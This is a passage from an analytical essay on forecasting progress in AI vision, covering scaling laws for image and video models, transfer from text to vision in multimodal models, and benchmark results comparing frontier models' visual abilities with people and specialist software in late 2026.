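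The five-year date is too late if "feasible" means that some company could pay for the run, because frontier training budgets passed 10²⁴ FLOPs before the paper came out. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, from February 2025, is more than a hundred times higher. Growing from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOPs at four to five times a year would take about six years, which is close to the forecast, but that growth rate comes from frontier models, which are already past 10²⁴ FLOPs.

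"Feasible" could also mean that the method is worth the compute it needs, which is much less certain. Yan and colleagues note that MAE and DINO reached comparable accuracy with 4.6 × 10²⁰ and 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Pixel prediction would take over 2,000 times as much compute as either. Cheaper compute lowers the price of all three methods, so it doesn't make pixel prediction more competitive. Developers would need another reason to choose it, such as getting both recognition and generation from one simple model. It would be clearer to forecast a checkable result, such as someone training a next-pixel model that reaches 80% on ImageNet by 2031.

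### Video diffusion: a forecast tested at nine billion parameters

For video, a team at the car-parts company Valeo has tested a forecast over a larger jump in model size. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained more than 200 diffusion transformers on film from car cameras. The models had 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters and learned to continue a clip from its first frame. With C in trillions of FLOPs, the best losses followed

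L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 · C^(−0.154)

Before training a model with 9 billion parameters, Besnier and colleagues predicted that it would reach a loss of 0.0753 after 10 million samples. It reached 0.0781 after 12 million. They report this as an error of 3.6%, which makes the forecast look better than it was, because their 1.1-billion-parameter model already had a loss of 0.0828. Predicting no improvement over that model would have given an error of only 6%. The predicted improvement was 0.0075, and the actual improvement was 0.0047, or 63% of that.

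The team thinks this probably happened because training became unstable at 9 billion parameters and they had to cut the learning rate to a tenth. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) had already fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size in such models. A forecast that assumes the same training recipe at every model size can fail when the recipe has to change.

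Longer training can only bring a model closer to its own minimum loss, so it can help less than a larger model even though its scaling exponent is higher. For a fixed model, the loss fell with the number of samples at an exponent of about 0.74, compared with 0.21 for model size. But the fitted minimum for the 1.1-billion-parameter model was 0.078, only 0.005 below its loss after 10 million samples. Moving to 9 billion parameters was expected to lower the loss by more than that.

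Repeating the same footage did little harm. Besnier and colleagues cut the data for a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55 while keeping the number of training samples the same. The model trained on each clip about 200 times, and its loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They suggest that repetition works because diffusion training adds new noise each time. But the increase in loss cancels most of the gain from doubling the model's size, and larger models may need more variety. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt forecasts that treat the hours of available video as a hard limit.

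### When a lower loss does not mean a better model

Besnier and colleagues also measured the quality of the generated videos, using distances similar to FID but computed from the features of video networks. As the model grew from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, its loss improved. The distance also improved with one network's features, from 89.5 to 75.9, but worsened with another's, from 33.9 to 37.2.

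In *Abra*, each measure of quality improved predictably with compute, but the best balance between model size and data depended on the measure. The best FID required data to grow much faster than model size, while the best match between images and captions required model size to grow faster than data. Recognition from frozen features did best with far fewer tokens per parameter than generation. A developer who trains for the lowest loss may therefore get a model that is weaker in some other ability than it could have been with the same compute.

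The mismatch can also lead forecasters to mistake a flattening loss curve for the end of progress. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their generative models of 32×32-pixel images to classify ImageNet. Classification error kept falling as model size increased, following a smooth power law, even after the generative loss had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss apparently reflected much of what the models learned about objects.

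In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error using a test with exact answers. (They are not the group that tested Veo 3.) A video model receives a picture of a solved 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine moves, and must generate a video of the moves. The camera shows only three faces, so the model has to keep track of colours that leave the picture and come back. A frame counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers have the right colour after a move.

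After training on the same 1.5 million videos, a model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than one with 70 million, but only 3.67% of its frames were correct, compared with 41.00% for the smaller model. The gap was even larger at equal compute. At about 0.1 petaflop-days, the small model got 44.6% of frames right and the large one 0.3%. With 30 times as much compute, the large model reached 83.7%. A forecaster who had tested only the early versions would have picked the wrong model.

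One likely reason is that the loss averages over the whole video, most of which doesn't depend on the colours. In one run, a model with 270 million parameters drew a convincing cube early on, but needed 17 times as much compute to first get every sticker right in the same example. Within a single model, lower loss generally went with higher accuracy. The loss is therefore a reasonable guide to progress during one training run, but a poor one for comparing models of different sizes.

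Guo and colleagues also tried to forecast the compute needed for 98% accuracy. They fitted one power law to the middle third of their best results and another to the final third, and the two forecasts differed widely. They present the numbers only as illustrations. But on both curves, removing the last errors takes much more compute, especially if all nine moves in a video have to be right.

The amount of compute also depended heavily on how the model received the problem. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters, given the sticker colours as symbols instead of video, got 94% of final states right after 20 moves and used about 0.008 petaflop-days. Training a video model with 20 million parameters to also track the symbols raised its share of correct frames from 31.1% to 67.3%, with the same number of videos. A scaling curve fitted to the original training method would not have predicted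 this gain.

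## What carries over from text to vision

The scaling laws in the previous section predict a vision model's loss from its own size, data and compute. But most models that answer questions about images start from a pretrained language model. If the language model supplies most of the ability, progress on text benchmarks should predict progress on visual ones. Recent experiments suggest that text benchmarks predict average visual scores quite accurately, but particular visual skills much less well.

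### Predicting image scores from text scores

*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports that models with better text scores on one public leaderboard tend to have better image scores too. Across 17 models the rank correlation is 0.79, and ten more points on text go with about 2.3 more points on images. To test the relationship under controlled conditions, Li, Wang and colleagues built over 150 vision-language models from 34 language models, which came from seven families and had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. All of the vision-language models used late fusion, with the same SigLIP encoder, training recipe and source of images, so differences in score should come from the language model or the amount of multimodal training.

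The method reduces each language model's text results to one number, the capability score S. Li and colleagues tested the models on 40 text benchmarks covering knowledge, language, mathematics and logic, and subtracted the average score on each benchmark. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the differences between models. They kept enough combinations to cover 95% of the variation (three, in one of their fits). S is a weighted sum of a model's scores on these combinations:

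S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

The weights come from the same fit as the rest of the law, so S measures the kind of text ability that best predicts image scores. This may differ from general text ability.

The law itself is

P = ÂS + B̂ ln D + P₀, with B̂ = B₀ − BₘS

where P is the average accuracy on 35 image benchmarks and D is the number of multimodal training tokens, in billions. The term ÂS is what transfers from the language model. B̂ is the absorption rate, which sets how much the model gains from more multimodal data. Because Bₘ is positive, a stronger language model gains less from each doubling of the data.

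For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the fitted values are Â = 0.212, B₀ = 0.0160 and Bₘ = 0.0078. Compare a language model with S = 0 to one with S = 0.3, near the top of the range for models of up to 8 billion parameters. After 12.5 billion multimodal tokens, the stronger one leads by

0.3 × (0.212 − 0.0078 × ln 12.5) = 0.058

or 5.8 percentage points. Doubling the weaker model's data adds only 0.0160 × ln 2, or 1.1 points, so it would need about 37 times as much data to catch up. (This assumes that S has the same scale in the separate fit for base models.) By this law, a better language model is worth more than any likely increase in multimodal data.

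Li and colleagues tested the law on Qwen2.5-72B, which is far larger than the models used in the fit. The prediction was off by 1.92 points for the base version and 0.70 points for the instruction-tuned one. Predictions from parameter counts or plain averages of text scores were less accurate. The law also predicted results for whole model families left out of the fit. Removing the text tests most similar to image tests raised the average error for the 72B models only from 1.23 to 1.57 points, so the law doesn't seem to depend on a few closely matched tests.

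This is good evidence that text scores can substitute for an expensive training run, though the test at 72 billion parameters covers only two versions of one language model. An error of 1.92 points is also substantial, because for a model with S above 0.6, like this one, it corresponds to at least a fivefold difference in multimodal data.

A language model's text score also doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain from images. In the fits, instruction-tuned models started ahead of base models but generally gained less from further data. Where the base version improved faster, the two fitted curves crossed at a median of about 141 billion multimodal tokens, with one Llama model crossing at 85 billion and one Qwen3 model at 588 billion. The 10-billion-parameter Falcon3 had no such crossing because its instruction-tuned version improved faster.

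Eleven of the 40 text benchmarks had negative weights in S. Li and colleagues suggest that some language models score highly on such tests because they were optimised for the test format. The evidence for this is weak. When they refitted the law in six ways, only six benchmarks had negative weights in at least five of the fits. The Boolean expressions test, which had the most negative weight in the main fit, had a positive weight in four of the six. Text benchmarks also overlap in what they measure, so a negative weight doesn't show that improving a skill makes a model worse at vision.

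### What the average hides

The average in the law includes many tests of reading and reasoning. Ten of the 35 benchmarks are about science and mathematics, where a question about a circuit diagram may depend more on knowledge of physics than on visual perception. Five more are mainly about documents and tables. Li and colleagues also fitted the law separately to each group of benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from the average absorption rate in each fit.

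| Kind of benchmark | Number of tests | Transfer coefficient Â | Gain from doubling multimodal data, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 13 | 0.322 | 1.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 10 | 0.212 | 1.2 |
| Documents and tables | 5 | 0.228 | 1.8 |
| Following instructions, avoiding invented details | 7 | 0.245 | 0.5 |

Science and mathematics have the lowest transfer coefficient, though they should have the highest if language models mainly supplied reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because several of the general tests also require knowledge and reasoning, and because the coefficient partly reflects how widely scores vary on each group of tests. It is still evidence against a simple division in which text supplies reasoning and images supply everything else. Document reading improves most with extra multimodal data.

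Every model in the study used the same kind of vision encoder, so the law can't show how much a better encoder or higher resolution would add. A forecaster who applies it to future models is assuming that the encoder and resolution stay the same. The law might also fail for early fusion, which Li and colleagues did not test.

### Visual knowledge learned from text

To find out what in a text collection helps with images, researchers have to control the language model's training text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on chosen kinds of text, then connected each one to a vision encoder and trained it on the same images and questions. In one experiment, they trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law or literature.

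The models that did best on tests of counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles were trained on either text full of reasoning (code, mathematics and academic papers) or text that describes how things look (writing about art and food). Scores kept rising until reasoning text made up about 75% of the training data, while visual description gave most of its benefit in small amounts. The best mixture, with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, averaged 32.7% on image questions. The worst mixture in the search averaged 30.7%, so the choice of text made only a modest difference among the mixtures tested.

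The ability to reason about images seems to come more from the language model than the ability to perceive them does. Han and colleagues paired their language models with three vision encoders. As the share of reasoning text rose, scores on reasoning-heavy image questions improved similarly with all three, but perception scores followed no common pattern across encoders. In another experiment, removing perception examples from the final training on images lowered scores most on reading and general image questions, while removing reasoning examples did much less damage.

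Text still helps somewhat with perception. Han and colleagues built a test of 1,861 images in which models identify the object or scene present. The model trained on varied web pages did best overall, and its lead was clearest for objects that filled less than 60% of the picture. Han and colleagues suggest that varied text mentions more of the small things a scene can contain.

Some of these gains may not involve sight, because a language model can answer some image questions from their wording alone. Han and colleagues found that training on image questions without the images was a useful step in adapting a model. A higher visual score after better text training is therefore weak evidence of better perception, unless a test without images rules out guessing from the wording.

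### Training on text and images together

Transfer is easier to isolate in a joint model trained from scratch, because the researchers control all the data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added as much as 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved the model's answers in every category of image question, especially those that test knowledge and reading. It also improved image generation, even when the model had no caption to follow. Learning to describe images also improved generation, but learning to generate images had little effect on answering questions about them.

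Whether knowledge carries over between answering questions about images and drawing them depends on the concept. The study used computer-drawn scenes of simple objects and left one concept at a time out of one kind of training. A model that had answered questions about yellow objects, but had never drawn one, was no better at drawing them than a model that had never been trained on the colour. Knowledge of spatial relations, size and number did carry over from answering to drawing. With a little extra training, models that had drawn a colour learned to recognise it much faster than models new to it, but experience in recognising a colour didn't speed up learning to draw it. A test given immediately after training can therefore miss knowledge that makes the next skill faster to learn.

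Transfer from vision to text seems to be close to zero. Tong and colleagues measured it with perplexity, the exponential of the text loss (lower is better). Adding raw video to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text. On a second collection of writing, which differed more from the training text, every multimodal mixture did slightly worse than text alone. Text plus captioned images had the worst perplexity on both collections. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this, rather than the images, because the language of captions differs from ordinary prose.

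*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* complicates the result for video. In its test, which used 100 billion training tokens, half text and half visual data, video clips raised text perplexity by 0.052 and photographs raised it by 0.075, while plain coloured backgrounds lowered it by 0.211. The study concludes that complex images compete with text for the model's capacity. But the models of similar size that Tong and colleagues tested have perplexities of roughly 12 to 16, so video changes perplexity by less than half a percent. Whether video slightly helps or harms text may depend on the videos and the length of training. Neither study suggests that video makes a model much better at text.

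Different kinds of visual data can substitute for one another to a surprising degree. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. Models trained on only 20 billion of these tokens, plus 80 billion tokens of plain text, captioned images or video, all did better. They also trained models to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. With total training fixed at 200 billion tokens, raising the share of robot data above 1% barely improved results. In both cases, a forecast based on the amount of specialised data available would have been much too pessimistic.

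### Why vision's relative need for data grows

Text and vision don't make the same demands on a joint model as it gets larger. Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets. The best number of parameters (N) and of training tokens (D) grew with compute (C) as follows:

Text: N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53

Vision: N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

For text, extra compute should go almost equally into a larger model and more data. For vision, more of it should go into data. But a joint model has a single size, so what matters is how much text and visual data a model of that size needs. If N grows as C^0.47, then C grows as N^(1/0.47), and substituting this into the formula for D gives

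D_text ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

D_vision ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

The ratio of visual data to text therefore grows as N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies the ratio by 100^0.57, or about 14. At a trillion parameters, the ratio is about 51 times what it was at 1 billion. For example, if a 1-billion-parameter model did best with equal amounts of text and visual data, a 100-billion-parameter model would do best with about 14 times as much visual data as text.

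The 14-fold figure is uncertain, since rounding in the published exponents alone allows anything from about 11 to 19. Tong and colleagues compare models trained with up to 10²¹ FLOPs, but training a model with 100 billion parameters on just 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The image generators from Luma AI and Adobe discussed in the previous section did best when size and data grew at about the same rate, so the greater need for data may be specific to this kind of joint model and its visual features, rather than a property of images in general.

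If the asymmetry holds, developers of large joint models face a trade-off. Training on too few visual tokens leaves the model's vision short of what its size allows, but using enough of them while keeping the same proportion of text means training on more text than is compute-optimal. Developers often train language models on more than the compute-optimal amount of text anyway, so the trade-off may be less severe than the formula suggests.

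### How mixture-of-experts layers narrow the gap

Mixture-of-experts layers send each token to only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, so a model can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Tong and colleagues repeated their scaling experiments with models that have 16 times as many experts as they use for each token. In the table, "parameters" means those used for each token, and the last entry applies the same calculation as before to the new exponents.

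| Design | Best amount of text | Best amount of visual data | Growth in vision's relative need, 1 to 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward networks | C^0.53 | C^0.63 | About 14-fold |
| Mixture of experts | C^0.59 | C^0.64 | About 5-fold |

The gap between text and vision narrows because text now does best with more data per active parameter, while vision's need for data hardly changes. The experts supply the large number of parameters that text benefits from, so there is less reason to spend compute on enlarging the active part of the model. This design makes it easier to train one model well on both text and visual data.

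The trained models fit this explanation. In one with 256 experts per layer, far more experts specialised in text than in images, even though training encouraged the model to use all experts equally. Early layers had mostly text experts, and later layers had more experts that handled images or both. Using experts also improved performance at the same compute. Text perplexity fell from 15.06 to 12.49, and a score for how well generated images match their descriptions rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

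Joint training with experts reduced performance only slightly. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the joint model had a text perplexity of 12.3, against 12.0 for a text-only model with experts, and its generated images were about as good as those of a model trained only to generate images. For forecasting, this means a data requirement measured on one architecture may not apply to the next.

### When to introduce images

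The usual practice of adding images to a finished language model affects what transfers. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, studied the timing with models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and a pretrained vision encoder. For a given model size, their law is

L = L₀ + A · D_eff^(−α) ± B · ρ(R) · Φ

D_eff is the effective amount of data, which discounts tokens of the other kind. For the loss on captions, one text token counts as only 0.013 of a caption token. For the loss on text, one caption token counts as 0.44 of a text token. The last term measures the effect of shifting the training mixture toward captions, which lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss. R is the share of captions once they are introduced, and

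ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

turns this share into a number from 0 to 1, with k fitted to the data. Φ grows from 0 toward 1 as training on the new mixture continues.

With a fixed stock of text and captions, timing does not affect D_eff, because the model eventually sees the same tokens. Only the last term changes. If captions come late, they make up a larger share of the remaining training, so the caption loss ends lower and the text loss higher. Liew and colleagues tested this with a budget of 56 billion tokens:

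| Model size | When captions start | Caption loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | At the beginning | 1.149 | 3.410 |
| 300 million | After three quarters of the text | 1.049 | 3.534 |
| 300 million | After all the text | 0.990 | 6.314 |
| 1 billion | At the beginning | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 1 billion | After three quarters of the text | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 1 billion | After all the text | 0.871 | 5.854 |

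The most extreme schedule, which ended with training on captions alone, destroyed much of the model's skill with text, so developers would avoid it. The milder delay shows the trade-off more fairly. It lowered caption loss by 0.100 in the small model and 0.063 in the larger one, but raised text loss by about 0.13 in both.

Under the law, the advantage of late fusion shrinks with parameter count N as N^(−0.5). Going from 300 million to 1 billion parameters should therefore reduce the largest gap in caption loss from 0.159 to 0.087, and the measured gap was 0.095. At 100 billion parameters the gap would be about 0.01, but no run in the study came near that size.

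The lower caption loss did not consistently improve scores on image benchmarks, but the higher text loss came with worse text scores, so Liew and colleagues recommend early fusion. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also favours it, and reports that models trained on images only late in training rely too heavily on what they learned from text. But Liew and colleagues count the compute for text training in both schedules. A developer who already has a good language model does not need to repeat that training, so late fusion may still take less compute.

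The value of 0.013 is compatible with the evidence that text helps vision, because it is based on the loss on captions, while that evidence is based on benchmark scores. The captions in this study are short descriptions from web pages, and predicting them mostly requires naming what is in the picture. Image benchmarks also require a model to understand the question and reason about the answer. Text training can therefore raise a benchmark score without lowering the loss on captions much, so a forecaster needs to know which of the two a study reports.

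### When larger models do worse

If image scores followed language ability closely, larger models in a family should do better on nearly every visual task. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 open-weight models from four families and 29,386 questions per model. It compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question. A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model led by at least five.

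The smaller model had a clear lead in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8%, and the rest were ties or narrow leads for the smaller model. The rate of clear leads for the smaller model was highest (14.4%) on BLINK, a benchmark that tests visual perception, often across several images. On one BLINK task, choosing the piece that completes a picture, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 30-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter version also trailed the small one, by 22 points, so the 30-billion-parameter version's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token, may not fully explain its lower score. Across all benchmarks, 193 of the 375 cases remained after Saxena and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models.

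Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance, since a five-question lead can easily arise by luck in over 10,000 comparisons. Only 133 would pass an ordinary significance test if tested individually. Some cases also have little to do with vision, such as the smallest Gemma 3 beating the largest by 39 points on basic economics questions from a school science test. The stronger evidence comes from categories that showed the effect repeatedly in models from different developers, such as reasoning about several views of one scene, which showed it in all four families.

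The effect mostly disappears when the models differ greatly in size. When Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one won by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Only 96 of the 375 cases remained when the models were asked to reason step by step, partly because the smaller models got worse. Models in a family can differ in their vision encoders and training data as well as in size, so the study doesn't show that size itself causes the losses.

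These results are compatible with the law for average scores. An average over 35 benchmarks can be predictable to within two points even if the score for one skill falls by 20, because scores for other skills rise. The inverse-scaling results are a reason not to use the average to forecast a particular skill, such as comparing two camera views, especially between models of similar size. It is much safer to expect the larger model to do better when it is a hundred times the size of the smaller one.

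### Whether visual data could run short

If vision needs ever more data relative to text, the supply of visual data could become a limit. Tong and colleagues argue that high-quality text is close to running out, while vast amounts of unlabelled video remain largely unused. They don't estimate how much usable video exists, so we can't tell from their argument whether supply will keep up.

Their setup allows a rough estimate of how much video training would require. They sample video at one frame per second, and the encoder turns each frame into 256 tokens, so an hour of video yields about 920,000 tokens. A trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million hours, close to the amount Meta used for V-JEPA 2. By the formula for ordinary feed-forward networks, the optimal amount of visual data grows about 2,500-fold as a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. If a 1-billion-parameter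 model does best with 20 billion visual tokens, the usual ratio for text, a 100-billion-parameter model would need 50 trillion tokens, or about 55 million hours of video. Training on them would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, less than the largest runs of 2025, so compute would not rule it out.

The starting figure of 20 billion is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it. The hours of video needed also depend on how the footage is used. Sampling two frames per second would halve the hours, but neighbouring frames have much in common, so the model would learn less from the extra tokens. Repeating footage can also help, as it did for the driving models in the previous section.

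A shortage is more likely in particular kinds of visual data than in video as a whole. Carefully captioned images, which joint models need for answering questions, and recordings of robot actions are much scarcer than ordinary video. The transfer experiments suggest that developers can partly make up for such shortages with text and unlabelled video, as when 1% robot data was nearly enough. It is still unknown how well this works for reading small print or judging precise distances, where text seems to help least.

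## What frontier models can and cannot see in late 2026

By late 2026, the best general-purpose models read text in images about as well as people do, but they are much worse than specialised software at measuring depth or restoring damaged photographs. Scores for some skills depend heavily on which questions researchers choose. The same model counts objects correctly 83% of the time in one study and 28% in another.

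### A survey of 34 abilities

The broadest comparison comes from Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*. They tested six systems on 34 abilities, using 55 benchmarks. The systems are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Where they could, the researchers compared the results with human scores or with a reference model, usually one built for the task. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the six on every ability in this table:

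| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | – | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | – | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | – | 95.8 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 78.4 | – |
| Counting | 82.7 | – | 94.0 |
| Depth, relative error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 | – |
| 3D reconstruction, error (lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 | – |
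| Restoring damaged images, decibels | 17.7 | 30.7 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 | – |

The models do best when naming, reading or reasoning about what is in a picture, and worst when the answer has to be exact. In restoration, a 13-decibel gap means about 20 times the squared error. When GPT-6 Astra brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result looked convincing, but four pins had become five and the lettering on a banner had changed.

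Some of these gaps may reflect limits on the models' output more than on their vision. A dedicated depth model gives a value for every pixel, while a general model has to describe the scene in text or code. Rasheed and colleagues built many of the depth maps from a limited number of surfaces and distances that the model supplied, which loses fine detail even if the model perceived it. For restoration, GPT-6 Astra wrote instructions for a separate image generator, so the low score partly reflects that generator. The pathology result is harder to explain this way. The models could often find cell nuclei but had trouble distinguishing their types, which suggests that they lack specialised visual knowledge.

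Comparisons with the reference models also need care, because several of those models are not specialists. All six systems beat the reference score of 46.5 for finding a described object in a 3D scene. The paper's text calls this reference a specialist, but the score belongs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier general-purpose model. People score 95.0 on the task, far above GPT-6 Astra's 73.8. The references for medical questions and for reasoning about satellite images are also earlier general-purpose models, so beating them shows progress between generations of general models, not an advantage over dedicated software. The text and the main table also disagree in places. For tracing objects through a video, the text puts the best model 7.9 points behind the specialist, but the table gives 84.5 for the model and 91.0 for the specialist, a gap of 6.5. The figures used here are from the table.

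The six systems also differ greatly on some tasks. Their scores for reading text all lie between 93.8 and 98.1, but their scores for object detection range from 31.1 for Fable 5 to 89.1 for GPT-6 Astra, and their scores for marking the joints of a human body range from 19.6 to 75.2. A forecast of when "AI" will have such an ability should specify whether one model is enough or most leading models must have it.

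### Tests that people find easy

Several groups have built tests from problems that an ordinary adult can solve by looking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 problems that are hard to solve at a glance. They involve counting scattered shapes, following a rope through a tangle, or comparing details in different parts of a picture. A program generated each problem from random positions and curves, and an image generator then made it look like a photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per problem. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

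The more objects a picture contained, the larger the share that models failed to count. When following a path, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. When comparing two panels, they missed most of the differences, and some models nearly always answered that there were none.

ActiveVision's results date from July 2026 and do not include GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so the 10.6% figure is not current. A newer test suggests that at least one of the skills has improved quickly. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by ByteDance, gave each model three tries at every question and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the line-tracing questions, and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. The pictures differ from ActiveVision's, so these scores can't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on that test.

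HumanSightBench has 2,876 questions, and three annotators had to answer each one correctly before it could enter the test. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, at 65.6%, but solved only 27.5% of the counting questions, even with three tries. One picture contained 106 rings of the same colour as a marked ring, and the model answered 56, 78 and 121. Another had a speech bubble containing the misspelled word "cirto". The model read it all three times as "Grito", Spanish for a shout, apparently because that word would have fitted the drawing.

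Another study, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and Elorian, tested how well people and models infer what a scene implies but doesn't show. It used 522 images and videos, with questions such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. Without the image or video, the model's score fell to 6.6%, so it was not getting most of its correct answers from the wording of the questions.

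Models sometimes outscore people, however. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, showed models a scene, described how one object would move, and asked about the result, such as which objects would then be closest to it. On photographs of robots' work tables, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and people 77.2%. People were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer, so they often seem to have judged the scene as it was before the movement. The photographs come from public robot videos, some of which the models may have seen in training.

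In simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2%. The human score is based on 120 answers and has a 95% interval of 55% to 72%, so the difference could be due to chance. Both did worse here mainly on questions about distance. How hard a task is for people is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard it is for models, and a model may be able to score higher than people do.

### Best-case ability and reliability

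A model that can solve a problem once may not solve it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, measured the difference with 544 elementary questions, 316 of which include an image. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variations. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed under stricter and looser rules. The last two columns of the table require a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly in four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

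| Model | One try | At least once in four tries | All sixteen answers | All sixteen, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

Part of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over sixteen answers. If each of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers had an independent 95.6% chance of being right, it would get all sixteen right 0.956¹⁶ = 49% of the time. It actually got them all right 80.5% of the time, so its errors are concentrated on particular questions.

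Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they almost always get at least one of the sixteen answers right. This is weak evidence of ability, because a model can meet that standard by solving one version of a question while failing another every time. Allowing GPT-6.2 Astra four tries instead of one raises its score by only 0.1 points, so most of its remaining errors seem to be ones it would repeat if asked again.

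In the same study, individual people working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and all but the weakest models in the table scored higher on a single try. Across the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbols, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

The apparent rate of progress depends strongly on which measure a forecaster chooses. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score rose by one point, while the stricter vision score, which requires sixteen correct answers, rose by 16 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the stricter score doubled. The vision scores come from only 51 groups of questions, so they are uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. A single-try score is a reasonable guide for someone who will check each answer, while a stricter measure is better for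 a camera system that runs unattended. HumanSightBench accepts the best of three answers, so it comes closest to measuring best-case ability, and its low counting scores probably overstate how well the models would count in practice on the same pictures.

### How much of the error is perceptual

In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most commonly misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). A language model assigned these causes by reading the answers, and a second model put the perceptual share at 72%. Each wrong answer counts equally, so the figure reflects weaker models more than frontier ones. The two weakest of the 18 models produced a third of the wrong answers, and the top five produced 9%.

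*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo et al.) attributes 53% of failures to perception, 41% to inferring what was not visible, and 5% to reasoning. But the 41% includes 21 percentage points for overlooking a decisive visible clue. Counting those as perceptual errors would raise perception's share to 74%, so the size of the perceptual problem depends partly on what counts as a perceptual error.

A more direct way to find the cause of an error is to change the question and see whether the error disappears. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) does this with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. One model, shown a picture of a moth from Europe and Asia, said it was native to the East Coast of North America. When asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, the model correctly agreed, so it had recognised the insect. The researchers can then repeat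 the original question with the moth's name in it. If the model now answers correctly, it knew the fact but couldn't recall it from the picture, and if it still fails, it probably doesn't know the fact. We can't learn much about frontier systems from models this small, but the method would work on frontier systems too.

FlowBench includes a similar check, in which Liu and colleagues showed models the scene after the movement so that they didn't have to imagine it. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by only 3.1 points on real photographs. It did not help the leading models at all in simulated rooms, which suggests that they have trouble judging distances in the picture rather than imagining the movement. This fits the poor depth scores in the wider survey.

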